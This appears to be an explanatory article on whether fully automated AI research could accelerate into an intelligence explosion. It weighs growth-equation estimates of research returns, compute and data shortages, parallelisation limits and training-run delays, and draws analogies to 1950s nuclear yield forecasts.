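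The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, when hit by neutrons. They expected lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons from fusion can break lithium-7 apart, which also produces tritium. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more uranium in the casing. Fission of the casing supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

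Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated people on nearby islands, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died.

Bravo is famous because it went badly wrong, which makes it a poor guide to how accurate such forecasts usually were. The rest of the 1954 series is a better guide. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a privately run website, lists the predictions made before the series, the revisions after Bravo, and the results. All figures are in megatons, with ranges in brackets.

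| Test | Original prediction | Revised after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five original ranges missed the actual yield. The designers revised the ranges after Bravo, and four of the five new ones contained the actual yield, partly because the designers had learned about lithium-7 and partly because they had made some ranges much wider. The exception was Koon, which produced about a tenth of its predicted yield. Neutrons from the bomb's first stage had apparently heated the second stage too early, so it compressed poorly. The revision had raised the estimate for Koon, moving it further from the actual yield.

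Even this series overstates how often nuclear forecasts failed, because it consisted largely of new designs that were being tested because their makers were unsure of them. Few people have heard of Nectar, whose yield came within about 6% of the original prediction. Popular history also leaves out most of the reactor measurements and weapons tests that went as expected, so nobody can calculate the rate of surprise from the well-known cases.

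LA-602 and the Bravo estimate both left out a nuclear reaction. LA-602's conclusion still held because its authors were trying to set an upper limit and assumed something worse than they believed for each unknown. The Bravo designers were making a best guess and put the unfamiliar reaction at roughly zero.

### Which of these advantages does AI research have?

AI researchers have something like a theory in the growth equations of Burtsev and of Cunningham and colleagues. Fermi's group tested their theory on thirty piles before relying on it, but nobody can yet test the growth equations on fully automated research.

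The physicists also measured quantities that stay constant, so once they knew how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, they could use that figure for every later reactor. The equivalent quantities for AI may change from one generation of models to the next.

The closest equivalent in AI research to the early subcritical piles is a small test, such as trying a new training method on a small model or scoring agents on a narrow problem. These tests are inexpensive and mostly safe, and they measure one part of a larger system, as the piles did. They also share the weakness of the 200-watt run. A trial with five agents cannot reveal a problem that appears only when a million of them compete for the same chips or repeat one another's mistakes. It could also miss an advantage, such as better division of labour, that appears only in a very large workforce.

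A limit like the one in LA-602 would be more useful than another best guess. To establish one, researchers would have to show that diminishing returns outweigh the gains from automation even on the assumptions most favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that recent AI is below the threshold, but their calculation doesn't establish such a limit because it uses rough central estimates, and a modest error in one of them could change the answer.

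The Hanford engineers did not know about xenon, but they could still keep a margin because they knew they could add fuel if the reactor was too weak. The team at Bikini could do nothing once their bomb turned out too strong. Similarly, a company that overestimates the feedback in AI research would have time to buy more chips or hire more people, but one that underestimates it might find out only after progress had sped up.

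## Would AI research speed up or slow down once automated?

Once AI systems did all the research, better software would provide more and better AI researchers, but the remaining improvements would get harder to find. Research would speed up if the first effect outweighed the second, and slow down if it didn't. Economists compare the two effects using an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

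### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation for AI as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so if A doubles, the same result takes half the compute.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- E is research effort, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed.
- λ (lambda) is the gain from more researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
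- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a company has a fixed number of researchers. When its software has become twice as good, the software's growth rate has halved, and the company needs twice as many researchers to restore it. If β is 0.5 instead, the growth rate falls by 29%, and the company needs 41% more researchers to restore it.

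Human staff don't multiply when the software improves, but AI staff would. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. Growth stays steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Burtsev's R has the same threshold but also accounts for delays and for gains that never reach the next system.

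Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates, but otherwise their values can differ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, the ratio λ/β is 1.39 and Ord's r is 1.14.

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, r can be above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* In the equation, that means β is above 0, but progress still accelerates if β is below λ.

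Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Their argument depends on the AI workforce growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that better software does not make progress accelerate when the workforce stays fixed.

### Does better software mean more researchers?

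The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is easiest to defend when A measures how efficiently a model runs. If an improvement halves the compute a model needs to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

Most estimates of r, however, measure how efficiently models can be trained. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model, and anyone estimating r then has to judge how many extra researchers the added ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

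The error could go either way. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. If ability matters more than numbers, a modest gain in ability could help far more than doubling the workforce. But if each doubling of A were equivalent to only 41% more researchers, effort would rise with the square root of A, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

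### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. AI software has improved at a fairly steady percentage rate while research effort has grown. In the equation, the rate stays steady only if the extra effort exactly offsets the harder ideas, so

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic. If software quality triples in a year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

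Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Both of these include values at which automated research would slow down.

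These values of r imply very different timelines. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 21 months at an r of 1.39, about three years and four months at an r of 1, and nearly twelve years at an r of 0.73.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort, because much of the work of training models never appears in a paper and fields borrow from one another. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the effort that produced residual connections, but counting every computer vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work.

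Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute made up about two-thirds of research costs. With compute and staff weighted by their shares of those costs, research effort grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 a year. They estimated that software quality grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.1, or about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

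This measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI also learns from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. The estimate of r is so close to 1 that a small increase would change the forecast from slowing to accelerating.

Even these estimates assume that compute grows along with the number of researchers. If only the number of researchers grew, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would divide r by three, putting all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues leave this correction out of their calculation and treat compute shortages as a separate uncertainty.

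### How growing compute could inflate r

It is also hard to separate the effects of better software and bigger computers in past data. Designs such as the transformer bring larger gains in large models than in small ones. As companies buy more chips, they gain more from these designs, and historical estimates count the extra gain as software progress. Chan and colleagues warn that this makes r look higher than it would be if the stock of chips stopped growing.

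The effect could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the efficiency of initial training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, the lower figure would give an r less than half as large.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for using a finished model. Ho and Whitfill note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up software progress. Their calculation would not capture that speedup because it assumes a constant rate of progress.

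### Tenfold in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how quickly automated research could accelerate. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of how fast training efficiency is improving. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. It takes about 8.5 doublings for progress to become ten times as fast, which they round up to nine:

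4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, what now counts as a year of software progress would take about five weeks.

The starting pace matters a great deal. Efficiency grows more than sixfold a year if it doubles every 4.5 months, but only threefold in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation. At that slower pace, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and progress would take about 29 months to become ten times as fast. This timeline starts from today's speed and leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers begin work, which would shorten every step.

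The value of λ is a more serious problem. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that doubling the workforce would less than double the pace, because people duplicate one another's work. In a footnote about earlier estimates, Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the available data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

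If we know only the ratio r, we know much less about speed, because speed depends on the difference between λ and β. The table holds r at about 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies only λ and β.

| λ | β | Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 2.6 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
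| 1.00 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

If λ is 0.5, progress takes almost four years to become ten times as fast. This also requires software to become about 15 million times as efficient, and progress might well run into a limit before then. In the original example, a 370-fold improvement is enough, which is less than the 700-fold gain since GPT-2. So even if r is above 1, progress may accelerate too slowly to count as an explosion.

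Experiments with many agents working in parallel give some evidence about λ. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents can solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may stop. That would suggest a λ well below 1. He acknowledges that the data are thin. The results also come from current agents, which may be worse at dividing up work than later ones.

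The equation itself may also fail in an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the number of researchers might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add. This model avoids the absurd result, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

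### Has AI already passed the threshold?

The 17-month example describes research after full automation. Today's AI works alongside people, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it falls short of self-sustaining acceleration, with a gain in research productivity of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when 15% is needed. They get the threshold by breaking the feedback loop into three steps and multiplying their strengths:

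loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability

Acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1.

The return to research and r are the same kind of ratio. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

The effect of software on capability is estimated from past models, whose scores on the index rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is assumed to have the same effect.

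They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining step, from capability to research, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points of capability, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

The 9% comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. The estimate assumes that AI had almost no effect on research productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released and had quadrupled it by the release of Opus 4.8. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The 16-point gain would have had to make research about twelve times as productive to reach that level.

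The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it covers only the work of researchers, while research also needs experiments. Both problems suggest that the true feedback loop is weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026) does not rule out a substantial acceleration.

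The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use the low end. At tenfold, with the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. Today's AI, at 9%, would already exceed that. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

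### Would full automation be enough?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the missing step, which gives some idea of what full automation would change. They start by estimating how many more copies of a model would be as useful as a one-point increase in its ECI score. Older Epoch AI data imply 15% to 30% more copies. At 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, each doubling would be as useful as having about two to four times as many AI researchers. This supports Chan and colleagues' assumption that the workforce at least keeps pace with software quality.

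But AI researchers are only one input. A company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget that matches its contribution. If a third of research spending goes on running AI researchers, 15% more of them raises research effort by about 5%. At that share, one ECI point, which is equivalent to 15% to 30% more researchers, would raise research productivity by 5% to 10%, which is below the threshold.

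Running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach 15% per point at the high end of the range, and essentially all of it at the low end. Full automation would end spending on human researchers, but experiments would still need chips. How much of the budget experiments would take is unknown because companies don't publish these shares. The figure for extra copies is also weak because it combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

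Software progress might also accelerate without many of AI's abilities improving any faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities contribute to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If broad capabilities depended on data that stayed scarce, they could improve at an ordinary pace while gains in algorithmic efficiency accelerated.

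### Why Naam finds a larger gap

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI. On the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues, where a loop sustains itself at 1, his claim puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Their own figure is 0.56, which means the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Part of the difference may come from how much AI helps researchers today. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, rather than fourfold. If the same 16 points produced those gains, each point would add 2% to 4%, and the loop would need to be three and a half to seven times stronger. One generous survey answer is therefore enough to make a gap close to Naam's much smaller.

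Cunningham and colleagues' gap comes from measuring a loop in which people still do much of the work, so the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more tasks. But Naam says that even fully autonomous researchers would face diminishing returns at every step, so automation alone would not close the gap he describes.

If research effort rose in proportion to software quality, Naam's loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which implies very harsh diminishing returns. The lowest end of Ho and Whitfill's intervals is 0.38. To defend this gap, Naam has to argue either that their estimates are much too high or that better software adds far fewer useful researchers than Chan and colleagues assume. His evidence on parallel agents supports the second claim. Fixed experimental compute would also account for some of the gap.

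Naam also uses OpenAI's records to argue that full automation is a long way off. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks without human help even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. That is good evidence that people still have to step in, but not much evidence about how strong the feedback loop would be once they no longer had to.

### Anthropic's faster progress

More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports on a METR study based on extensive access to the company. METR found that as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of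 the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's contribution.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had data removed from the public version. Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* argue that the company's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster.

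Even if METR is right, the loop could still be below the threshold, because a loop that weak can also double the pace of progress. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, if a company keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate, a loop of strength L below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by at least 1/(1 − L). A loop halfway to the threshold, with L = 0.5, is enough to double it. In that case, Anthropic's pace would level off at the higher speed instead of continuing to rise.

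## Could shortages of computing power, data or time hold it back?

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not the chips, data and time their work requires. Full automation could multiply the number of researchers within months while adding little to these other resources. The pace of progress would then depend on how far extra thinking can make up for the resources that remain scarce.

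### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If a company gained a thousand times as many researchers and no new chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. They could respond by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas before testing them, or testing on smaller models. But some questions may have no answer short of a large experiment. Economists cover both possibilities with one formula:

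Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is research labour, and E is experimental compute (in the growth equation, E stood for research effort). The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable. When ρ is below 0, research needs both, and a fixed supply of either caps output.

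Suppose a is 0.5, and L, E and Y all start at 1. If L rises a hundredfold and E stays the same, output at ρ = −1 is

(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5)^(−1) ≈ 2

and at ρ = 0.5 it is

(0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² ≈ 30

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1−ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table gives output for several values.

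| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

A ceiling rules out endless acceleration but can still allow a large speedup. At ρ = −0.25, research could become up to sixteen times as productive, enough to make a year's progress at today's pace in a little over three weeks.

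Some evidence suggests that AI companies could save compute by predicting which experiments will fail and skipping them. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. If nine in ten experiments fail, perfect prediction would let a company run ten times as many successful experiments on the same chips, but skipping failures could not increase the number any further.

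### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimate of this elasticity for AI companies. It uses figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it should respond by increasing its compute per employee.

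When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers close substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

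The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The company has shifted its spending heavily toward the cheaper input, which implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose its largest training run also uses a hundred times as much compute as before. Each full-size experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 0.

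If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion on fixed hardware requires only that returns to research effort (r) exceed 1, the same condition as in the growth equation. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of humans could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on labour's share of research costs. If that share is one-third, r must exceed 3, and among Ho and Whitfill's estimates, only the very top of the range for language models is that high.

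Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Josh You estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would not distort either result if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be off if it changed over the decade. The second analysis also needs the number of full-size experiments at each company to vary, and the assumption fixes that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result "could be badly wrong".

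The first analysis has better data, but its result is sensitive to how it measures prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but under their own conditions, an elasticity below 1 makes an explosion implausible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

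More years of the same data might not settle the question, because the two analyses differ on what counts as a useful experiment. Raw compute is the right measure if tests on small models stay useful as the largest models grow, but if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the right measure is the number of full-size experiments.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need, and could continue to do so even on fixed hardware. This holds for experiments on a model of a given ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a company also uses better algorithms in its main training runs, so greater efficiency doesn't change how many full-size experiments it can run. For example, if its largest training run takes a third of its chips for three months, an experiment of that size will too, even with better algorithms.

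### Gains that small experiments miss

Most past software progress may have come from designs that give large models the biggest gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

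Most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested less than doubled efficiency. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of language model common before the transformer. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements' effects partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data and other untested changes added, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

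Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If this trend held up to the amounts of compute in use by 2023, switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured logarithmically, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could account for.

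Their results also show how growth in computing power can look like software progress. A technique called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each word, makes training about twice as efficient as it is for an ordinary transformer, whatever the model's size. Compared with an LSTM, the same models seem to improve by 63% a year, but only because each new one is larger, so this apparent progress would stop if computing power stopped growing.

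Automated researchers that could run only small tests would underrate a design like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small models but better in large ones.

Their result conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which searched data from published models for gains that grow with scale and found that they contributed little. Their controlled experiments are better evidence on this point than a fit to published models, which differ in many ways at once. But their largest models had only about 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than commercial models. The factor of 352 is therefore a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot.

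### Learning about large models from small ones

Researchers usually deal with limited compute by extrapolating as well. They train a series of small models, plot how performance changes with size, and extend the curve. Chan and colleagues note that this already works from very small scales and expect that more research could improve it. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this view, since comparing the slopes across several sizes of tiny models was enough to reveal the transformer's growing advantage.

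The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived a rule from a series of models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it gave too little weight to training data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original study. Chan and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that extrapolation works, although the second corrected the first. The error was significant but not disastrous. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a company following the older rule at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the newer rule.

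Automated researchers would also have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to full-size ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this ability by a factor x, which multiplies the number of useful experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. A constant x makes research more productive but doesn't affect whether it accelerates, because the number of experiments is still fixed. To remove the ceiling, automated researchers would need to learn as much from a test at a millionth of full size as they once did from one at a thousandth, and then keep improving. Nobody has measured whether x is rising.

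Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way companies might cope with a shortage of computing power. Companies may have found algorithms that favour large models because they were buying more chips every year and had no reason to look for anything else. If their compute stopped growing, they might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but small models have so far gained efficiency much more slowly than large ones. However, the researchers with the most money were not trying to improve small models.

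### Tasks that still need people

Before full automation, a few tasks that only people can do may delay all the others. If those tasks take 10% of a project's time and AI does the rest instantly, the project becomes ten times as fast, or a hundred times as fast if they take 1%. So how quickly the human share shrinks matters more than its size at any one moment.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model in which each improvement in AI lets the same chips do more research and reduces the number of tasks that require a person. The remaining human tasks limit progress, but that limit can keep rising as those tasks become fewer. However, the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show that fully automating the research would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

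Hardware research could supply some of the missing compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps to design chips, and better chips run more automated researchers. The model also includes economic feedback, in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra money pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

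Cunningham and colleagues, who use the same method, give a simple test for two linked kinds of research. For a field to keep growing at a steady percentage, each 1% improvement has to raise the amount of progress per year by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises software progress by only 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises chip progress by only 0.7%. Alone, both would slow down. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in either raises progress in the other by 0.3%. The test compares the product of the two shortfalls with the product of the two cross-effects:

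0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The cross-effects are larger, so software and chips accelerate together. If each cross-effect were 0.2, their product would be 0.04, and both would still slow down.

Davidson and colleagues used recent trends in AI to simulate what happens when AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other fields. In the simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

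The simulation is simple and mainly useful for showing that partial automation outside software could matter. It is weaker evidence about dates. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest, so it is unknown whether AI would take over those tasks "fast enough".

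### A million researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, some work has to be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

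He uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of dividing and coordinating research. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the available labour and equipment. Suppose a company has a million automated researchers but can keep only 50,000 of them usefully busy. Adding another million would not increase its research effort, but better tools for dividing the work could double it. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, are an early example of such a tool.

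What happens after full automation then depends partly on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, r decides the outcome as before.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less quickly.
- If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

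An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model. An r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

A new copy of an automated researcher can start with everything the other copies know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's copies differ from one another much less than people do, though developers could train them to differ more than people do.

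The best available measurement suggests that current agents gain little from extra spending beyond a certain point. METR let an agent spend increasing amounts of money on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly.

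That result comes from a single run and doesn't isolate the problem Trammell describes. The agent may have stopped improving because it had used up the ideas it could find, which would happen even if it worked alone. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. If a group of 1,000 did hardly better than a group of 100, crowding would be the likely reason.

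### Waiting for training runs

A model can't help design its successor until it has been trained, and the largest training runs take three months or more. Adding automated researchers would not by itself shorten that wait. Each training step starts from the result of the last. Trammell notes that more chips allow more runs side by side, but finishing a single run sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips.

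Eth and Davidson argue that companies could keep shortening their training runs as algorithms become more efficient. But shorter runs would also mean a smaller improvement in each new model, unless efficiency rose quickly enough to make up for the lost training time. Suppose efficiency has risen eightfold on the same chips. A company could repeat its old three-month run in about eleven days, but it would get the same model again. If it trained for three months, it would get the benefit of eight times the compute. A one-month run would give it the benefit of about 2.7 times the compute of the old run.

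The direct evidence that AI can shorten training is still modest. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%. That would save less than a day on a ninety-day run.

Companies can also avoid the wait by improving a finished model through post-training. Reasoning models are the best evidence that this can produce large gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute for initial training. But reasoning models also need substantially more computing power to run, so a company with fixed hardware could run fewer automated researchers. Nobody knows how many gains of this size a company could make before it needed to train a new model from scratch. If it reached that point soon, the length of a training run would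 limit how sharply progress could speed up.

### Data without an answer key

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and the supply is running short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate good work to a system already better than they are.

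Researchers disagree about how far improved software can make up for a shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most past algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data, which would make the shortage less serious. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. If he is right, software research depends on a supply of better data. Cunningham and colleagues think companies can probably benefit only once from filtering out poor text, but that data for post-training may be easier to expand, perhaps by having AI design the exercises.

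Models can still make their own training data wherever a program can check their attempts, as in mathematics. But some parts of AI research can only be checked slowly. The value of a new research direction may become clear only after months of work and a large training run, so a model learning to choose directions would have very few examples to learn from. A company with a million automated researchers could try many more directions than people ever have and record the results. But each attempt would use computing power, so a shortage of chips would also limit the data available for learning this kind of judgment.

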